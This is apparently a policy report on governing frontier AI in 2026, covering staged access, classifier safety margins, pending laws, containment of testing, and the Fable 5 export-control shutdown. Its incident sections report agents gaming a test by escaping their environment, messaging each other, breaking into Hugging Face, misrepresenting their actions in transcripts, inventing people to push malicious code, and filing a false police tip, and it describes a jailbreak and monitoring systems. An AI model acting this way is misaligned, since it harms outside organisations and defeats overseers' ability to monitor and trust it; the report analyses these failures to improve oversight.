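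Critics also object that staged access concentrates power. A company on the list can repair its products months before a competitor can, and whoever draws up the list can do favours. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners. CNBC reported in July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun to decide who got access. A White House official denied this and said that all decisions about timing and scope rested with the companies. The order describes a joint process, in which developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners".

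The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a government that secretly gives the Republican Party's national committee early access to these models before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but under the present arrangement it would be hard for outsiders to find out. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, similarly warns that decisions about who may use these models are moving quietly out of open politics.

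Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Anthropic named its main partners in April without obvious harm. A government could publish the criteria for joining, the number of applicants it rejected and how long decisions take. It could also let rejected applicants, such as hospitals, appeal, and reserve places for makers of industrial equipment and maintainers of widely used free software.

### The safety margin in a classifier

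A developer that wants to sell a cyber-capable model to everyone has to judge requests instead of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

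A wider margin misses fewer harmful requests. It can also protect against a minor jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. But it blocks more harmless requests, and how much that matters depends on how rare harmful ones are. As an invented example, suppose a developer receives a million requests about security, 1,000 of them harmful.

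| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked, in total | 19,980 | 79,920 |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 60,000 more harmless ones, or 1,500 for each harmful request stopped. If each blocked harmless request wastes $5 of an engineer's time, stopping one more harmful request costs about $7,500. That is worthwhile if the average harmful request would lead to more than $7,500 in damage. But if nine in ten attackers could get the same help from a free model, the wide margin would keep help from only 4 of the 40, at a cost of about $75,000 each.

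Safeguards burden some users more than others, which averages don't show. Someone building a shopping website rarely sends a request that comes close to being blocked, whereas someone defending a hospital's network may do so all day. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, so the defender usually gets some answer. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The burden is therefore greatest for engineers who do security work but haven't been vetted.

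The Fable 5 case in June shows how a government can push a developer towards too wide a safety margin. Researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The government imposed export controls after learning of this. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration, so the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It says the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

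Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but anyone with access to the other models could check the claim, and the company admits that its own fix has drawbacks. A regulator that asks only whether someone can get past a safeguard will always find that someone can, and will keep asking for wider margins. The better test is what the person gains by doing so. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks starts with that gain and also covers how many kinds of attack the jailbreak opens up, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

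### The law in December 2026

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model at home. The president's June order set up a voluntary framework. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, such as the power to impose export controls, which the government applied to Anthropic's models on 12 June and lifted on 30 June.

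Just Security argues that the president couldn't have made permits mandatory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. The administration has mostly made requests instead. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, because a developer that has watched the government cut off a competitor's product is unlikely to refuse. That choice does not seem voluntary. But developers don't have the published conditions or the right to challenge a refusal in court that would come with a real licence.

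Some developers may not know whether the White House framework for testing AI models covers them. Officials finished it in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Large companies have seen the framework, but most open-source developers have not, as Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

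Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test soon becomes training material. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* sensibly suggests that officials keep the tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell in advance whether they face a review.

On 29 September the president also signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the president called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves room to make its steps law later. In October the White House task force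 that oversees the accord told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December. Each company is now supposed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if no one had checked anything yet.

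States and the European Union have passed binding laws, though none of those in the next table makes a developer wait for approval.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
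| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Test models and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |

California's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. New York uses the same revenue figure and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A small laboratory that publishes the weights of a dangerous model would therefore escape the main duties in both states. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

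The EU's threshold depends on the model instead of the company's income. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of such models lose the Act's open-source exemptions, so on paper the duties apply to a Chinese laboratory that offers one with open weights in Europe. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but would find it harder to collect from a company with no office or customers in Europe.

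### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, relying on independent organisations to evaluate models and setting no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its first version was developed in seven weeks from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

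Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators but would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, the bill might mainly give developers the rules and rights they now lack.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which seems to describe the Hugging Face break-in exactly. The draft also includes powers to limit the pace of development and to halt a model in an emergency. It is the strongest of the three and the only one that currently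 has backing from both parties, though only one Republican has backed it so far.

Most of the SAFE AI Act, except for the emergency orders, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, its testing rules would start in September 2028. At the current lag, open-weight developers could catch up to the American frontier two to four times in those 18 months. Some of the delay is hard to avoid because the government would need to hire evaluators. Congress could fund the hiring now, before it agrees on the rest of the Act.

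FRONTIER would probably push the least development elsewhere, because it requires the least of developers. Its evaluators could still embarrass a careless developer, and the government could still block a model. But without standards, a developer couldn't know in advance what would get its model blocked, and that uncertainty could be worse for a company planning a release than a strict rule.

### Whether to require approval before release

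The case for approval is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them. Approval also protects a careful developer from competitors who skip the tests. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic says that government should be able to block unsafe releases and that the same rules should bind every frontier developer. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals found hard to meet, but it still supports government's power to block releases after having its own product blocked in June.

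Some opponents worry mainly that the government could abuse its power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for reasonable safety measures and later for changes in what a model tells people about politics. The Center for American Progress, which disagrees with the institute about most things, has much the same fear. But it would accept a temporary power to restrict a model if the government had to disclose when it used the power, the courts could review that use and Congress could override it.

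Others expect that requiring approval for releases would help China. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and drive foreign customers to Chinese ones. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, responded to a new Chinese model in July by saying, "This is how you lose the AI race." OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

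The government has little control over Chinese models. Its framework explicitly exempts open models once they are released, and depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). "China doesn't care about that," the source added. After the June export controls, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to become an attractive back-up for some customers. He also told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that no other country came close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. Requiring approval may therefore drive some customers away from American developers without causing many laboratories to move abroad.

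Requiring a licence for a hosted model would add little to a 30-day test with a deadline, because the developer can still correct or withdraw the model. Requiring approval seems justified for publishing weights that would give attackers a large capability gain over anything they can already download. Few releases would meet that description, so the queue for approval would be short. The rule's weakness is that a foreign laboratory could publish such weights anyway, as Moonshot did with a model that matches Mythos 5. An American rule would then have given defenders a few more months.

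The law could let developers release a hosted model unless officials object in writing within 30 days. If officials did object, a judge could hear the dispute quickly, and in private where the evidence was classified. They would then have to justify each delay, and a small developer would be treated the same as a large one with White House connections. An overworked agency might miss a deadline and let a dangerous model through. To reduce that risk, the law could allow the agency one short extension for models that scored above a set level on its first test.

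### Writing in the review

A release rule needs an update process that doesn't depend on Congress noticing each new model. LawAI, advising California in 2025, recommended that the law include a statement of its purpose, require regular reviews, and name someone with the information and expertise to update it. California adopted part of this in SB 53, which has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. Only the legislature can make those changes, and it may ignore the recommendations. An annual recommendation is also slow for models that rivals match within seven months.

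A rule's purpose clause affects how long officials can justify a restriction. An official can defend almost any restriction forever if its stated purpose is "to make AI safe". If the purpose is instead "to keep a capability from attackers until defenders have repaired the flaws it reveals", the official eventually has to admit that the repairs are done or that attackers already have the capability.

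A review clause for staged access might end the restriction after 12 months unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. The agency would also have to review the restriction within 30 days of the release of any publicly downloadable model that performs about as well as the restricted one on the agency's tests. If it missed that deadline, verified defenders would automatically get access to the restricted model. Access would be automatic because officials are blamed for attacks that follow a loosened rule but not for late reviews, which gives them a reason to delay.

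The agency should choose its measurements before the rule starts, so that neither side can pick the convenient ones later.

| Measurement | Reason to loosen | Reason to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain over the best free model, with the same tools and budget | Close to zero | Large, and growing between releases |
| Share of the flaws found that users have repaired | Most of the urgent ones | Low, while rivals are still months behind |
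| Harmless requests blocked, among verified defenders | Rising, with no fall in misuse | Low, while misuse rises |
| Defenders' use of foreign models, beyond the general trend | Rising after the rule began | No change, while attackers use the domestic model |
| Attacks that investigators trace to covered models | Few, despite good monitoring | Rising |

The measurements can conflict. Suppose a rival publishes an equal model when users have repaired only a third of the flaws. The unrepaired flaws are a reason to keep the restriction, but it no longer protects the users who have them. The agency should then immediately give the model to more defenders and focus on getting patches installed, rather than extend the restriction because repairs are late.

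Officials should also start loosening rules with the steps they can reverse. They could narrow a classifier's safety margin for verified defenders, watch for misuse for a month, and then do the same for everyone. They should allow the publication of weights last. When officials tighten rules, a hospital that has built its defences around a model will suffer if it loses access overnight. Except in an emergency, existing users should first get notice and a working substitute.

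## Preventing accidents during testing and internal use

A rule on releasing models would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI built it for research and never meant to release it. A model can also be more dangerous inside a laboratory than outside, because testers turn off safeguards and developers haven't finished safety-training early versions.

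### How the 2026 accidents happened

The July break-in began with the ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company asked agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves) to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

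According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines between 11 and 13 July, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The agents gained nothing from the intrusions, since most had already worked out the hidden codes. They kept going on the mistaken assumption that the automatic grader would check how they had found the codes.

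OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out. The next alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI connected the alarm to the break-in on 20 July and told the public a day later.

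OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined, agents had misrepresented their actions in the record. The trials were small, but they are worrying for anyone who monitors a model by reading its transcripts.

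OpenAI set the investigation's dates, could remove confidential material from the report, and kept its own response to the incident out of scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. A law could let investigators choose their own scope.

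The UK's AI Security Institute had a smaller accident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which models had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alarm detected it on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

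A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, much as in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access, checks that its tasks can be solved, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for reasons that made no sense, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A laboratory therefore can't find out whether a model is safe to connect to the internet by asking it what it would do. AISI (2026) concluded that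 test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic has had two sets of accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August because the first search had missed some files.

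Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic calls the impact minimal, but outsiders can't easily check that judgement because it left out many details to protect the organisations involved. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

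OpenAI had another accident on 20 September, when a mistake in the network's setup let an agent in training send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Accident | Time until discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | 11 days after agents got back onto the internet | Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own |
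| AISI, July | About 3 days | None found |
| Anthropic, false police tip | About 2 months, including the time to report it | Wasted police time |
| Anthropic, January | About 7 months | Unauthorised access to an outside system |
| OpenAI, September | 15 minutes | None reported |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's accidents had different causes but shared one failure, a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. The September case supports him, because OpenAI had extended its monitoring by then and found the problem about a thousand times faster than in July.

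### How biology laboratories do it

People who work with dangerous microbes have decades of experience in preventing accidents. American guidance defines four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than an ordinary bench and a sink. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for microbes such as tuberculosis that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Staff work in ventilated cabinets, and air flows into the laboratory from the corridor. At Level 4, staff who handle viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or use gloves built into sealed cabinets. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, so growing a large quantity of a microbe may require more containment than testing a small sample.

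An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering also needs a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two from outside. The committee has to approve the riskier experiments before they start. Staff train for the procedures they will use, and the institution has to report serious accidents.

Accidents still happen. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS and started an outbreak of nine cases that killed one researcher's mother. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university did not tell federal officials until the following year, after a campaign group had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's work on dangerous agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

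Nobody knows how many accidents go unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an infection rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, which counts only reported infections. If laboratories reported only half of their infections, the true rate would be 0.4 percent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, so a working reporting system should receive a steady flow of reports of minor accidents. A busy laboratory that reports nothing for years is more likely to be hiding or missing accidents than to be having none.

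### What carries over to AI

Most parts of the biosafety system have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Biosafety | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Containment levels | Test networks that are more isolated for more capable models | Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it |
| Committee approval | Approval before tests with safeguards off | There are too many tests to review each one |
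| Staff training | Drills, and clear authority to stop a run | Staff may have minutes to decide |
| Emergency shutdown | A halt system | It can't reach copies held elsewhere |
| Accident reports | Reports of accidents and near misses | Companies fear embarrassment and lawsuits |

A regulator could set AI containment levels based on both the model and the test. Ordinary models would need only access controls and logs. A cyber-capable model with its safeguards on would need live monitoring. If testers turned the safeguards off, they would also have to block the model's internet access or limit it to a short list of sites. The strictest level, for large groups of agents or models of unknown ability, would add separate hardware and an automatic halt. A new frontier model should start at the strictest level and move down as results come in, because a level based on its predecessor may be too low.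 OpenAI already does something similar with its danger levels. On 1 September, it concluded that its Astra model met the threshold for Critical, which requires stronger safeguards.

A committee could have prevented much of what happened in July by asking whether the task could be solved, whether the agent needed the internet, who was watching, and who could stop the run. OpenAI's monitors of agents' written reasoning were not running on ExploitGym. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. A committee can't review tens of thousands of runs, but it could approve a type of test for three months and look at it again when a more capable model arrived. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a similar check on training. Developers would have to write structured safety documentation before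 continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

The comparison is weakest on containment because an AI agent, unlike a virus, may try thousands of ways out and tell other agents which ones work. An inspector can certify a Level 4 laboratory and come back a year later, but a test network needs constant attack by models at least as capable as the ones it holds. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes such attacks, in which its strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding gaps is the purpose of these attacks, but it also suggests that others remain. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

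A model is also easier to copy than a virus, but a developer can stop every copy on its own machines at once, which no virologist can do with an escaped virus. Developers also have much better records. After missing the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no cases as serious as the same four. That is reassuring, though Claude was reviewing other Claude models, and an automatic reviewer can miss things.

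A system that stopped a run at every sign flagged by the first scan would interrupt a great deal of harmless work. That scan flagged about one transcript in 52, and only four incidents were serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower check that looks for attempts to escape or for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

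Near misses let a company learn before serious harm occurs, and OpenAI could have learned from the two reported in late May and on 27 June. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. OpenAI now lets any employee nominate an incident for publication. But a company that publishes its near misses looks worse than one that doesn't look for any. One remedy, suggested by the Texas A&M case, is to penalise hiding an accident much more heavily than having one. A regulator could also collect minor reports in confidence and publish only totals, so that companies didn't suffer for reporting honestly.

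### OpenAI's pauses and its new halt system

OpenAI twice paused work on its models in response to these problems. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. After the September accident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

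OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞 describes the measures in detail. During research, frontier training happens offline and monitors check everything the models produce. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job and calls the security team. A central control system can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output stops if the control system fails. That last feature is worth copying, because an agent that disabled the control system would also cut off its own output.

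The value of 35 seconds depends on how quickly someone gives the order. In July the agents exchanged about ten messages or files a minute on average, so they would share about six more in 35 seconds. In September, however, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job after people began reviewing the alert, long enough for about 1,500 messages or files at the July rate. Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would still allow about 300. The rule mainly helps by making stopping the default, whereas on 27 June the staff on call could let the test continue while they were unsure what they were looking at.

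OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is probably optimistic, since the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Perhaps more usefully, OpenAI also found, in a test it built afterwards, that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability have a reason to remove the classifiers that block hacking, but much less reason to remove everything else. They can keep monitors that only watch without affecting the measurement.

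Isolation can't protect internal use in the same way, because OpenAI's employees give the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages to see how it handles real work. The company calls this a large change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour first, keeps the classifiers on and continues to monitor everything, but it relies much more on the model behaving as it should. The UK replays are a reason for caution, since a model's answers about right and wrong did not predict what it did. A regulator that can inspect only a few things should probably prioritise the move from isolated research to internal use, which happens before any release rule would apply.

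### Who decides when work can resume

Rasmussen's satire about leaking viruses is largely a complaint that AI companies are under no outside control. In her story, a laboratory keeps quiet about a leak until the victims are about to report it. Other laboratories then announce their own leaks, and no authority intervenes.

Some of this is unfair to OpenAI. OpenAI says it didn't know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced this the next day, though METR's investigation did not cover that part. Rasmussen also portrays the laboratories as doing nothing to improve safety, but OpenAI had by then paused its training twice and moved it offline. The harm is different too, since nobody fell ill and the agents stopped when OpenAI ended their runs.

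Her complaint about outside control is harder to answer. After Texas A&M hid an infection, the federal government decided when the university's work could resume. In July, OpenAI made that decision for itself. It restarted its security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and reconnected agents to the internet a day after that. An outside reviewer might not have found the remaining flaw, but might well have asked why the agents had been exchanging messages, which OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's systems, a law could forbid the developer to resume that type of test until an outside reviewer accepts its explanation. The law could give the reviewer ten working days to object, to keep the ban from becoming indefinite.

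### The cost in speed and the risk of displacement

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or 12 to 20 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight rivals. The true loss could be smaller, because other work continued, or larger, because the largest run waited longer and staff moved from research to security. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company itself says the pause hurt its competitive position. Much of the lost time went to a one-off rebuild of systems that should have been stronger already. A developer that built them in advance would lose less time.

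The ongoing delay from a rule depends on how it handles approvals. Suppose a model needs ten risky tests, one after another, and each approval takes two days. Approving them separately delays the model by 20 days, while approving all ten as one type of test delays it by two. Working offline lowers test scores and also interferes with tasks that need live websites. Testers can partly solve this second problem by copying websites onto the isolated network.

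Containment rules should cause less displacement than limits on release, although nobody seems to have measured this. Customers won't switch suppliers over a rule they never notice, and defenders get the same model, perhaps a few weeks later. Containment also protects the developer, since the July agents attacked OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It may support this partly because its competitors would have to pay too, but it is unlikely to leave the country over a rule it asked for.

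A containment rule also stays useful after a rival catches up. Suppose the rule would prevent ten accidents a year, but a laboratory responsible for two of them moves its testing abroad. Displacement is then 20 percent, no matter how many good models rivals release.

A developer can escape such a rule by sending the risky work elsewhere without moving its headquarters. Some of this work is already outsourced, and all four of the cases that Anthropic described in September happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A rule should therefore make the developer responsible for every test of its unreleased models, regardless of who runs it or in which country. Government testers should meet the same standard.

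## Withdrawing a model in an emergency

Even if a developer keeps a model contained during testing, it may learn after release that customers can get past the model's safeguards. Officials then have to decide quickly, usually with poor information, whether to leave the model on sale. The US government faced this decision in June 2026 over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and for the first time it used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

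### From launch to shutdown and back

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to vetted defenders. Researchers at Amazon soon bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, which set off a 24-hour scramble. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and it refused. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed White House official later called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

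The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

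On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Lutnick said in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, which leaves the next company without guidance, as the Atlantic Council complains.

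### The disputed report

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a jailbreak serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds another reported motive, that outsiders had gained access to restricted models.

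Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company reproduced the report's one exploit demonstration with weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities.

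Many security specialists sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They accepted that these models can find flaws and write working exploits. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they denied only that this ability was unique.

Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on what the report showed. But part of the government's worry was about what might come next, and comparing models on the reported tasks can't resolve that. Someone who gets past a safeguard for a minor task may, with more work, get past it for a serious one. Anthropic's best answer is that government, British and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

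Anthropic added a new classifier against the technique anyway, but gave no figure for how many more harmless requests it blocks. According to the company, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the shutdown. If CAISI's testers rated the old safeguards that highly, it would have been useful for the department to consult them before 12 June.

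### Whether using a model is an export

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. They let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. An official in a hurry has good reason to use one, because the department doesn't have to give public notice or invite comments first. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

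The June letter fitted its stated legal basis badly. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter applied to every foreign person, including people from countries outside that set, such as Canada, and it did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

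The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in Seattle who gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague has exported it to Canada. The June order therefore depended on whether a company "releases" a model when the model answers someone's question. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

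The weights fit most easily into the rules because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them. So a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards.

It is harder to tell whether the rules cover a model's answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. But the letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer. Banning all answers would require some proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

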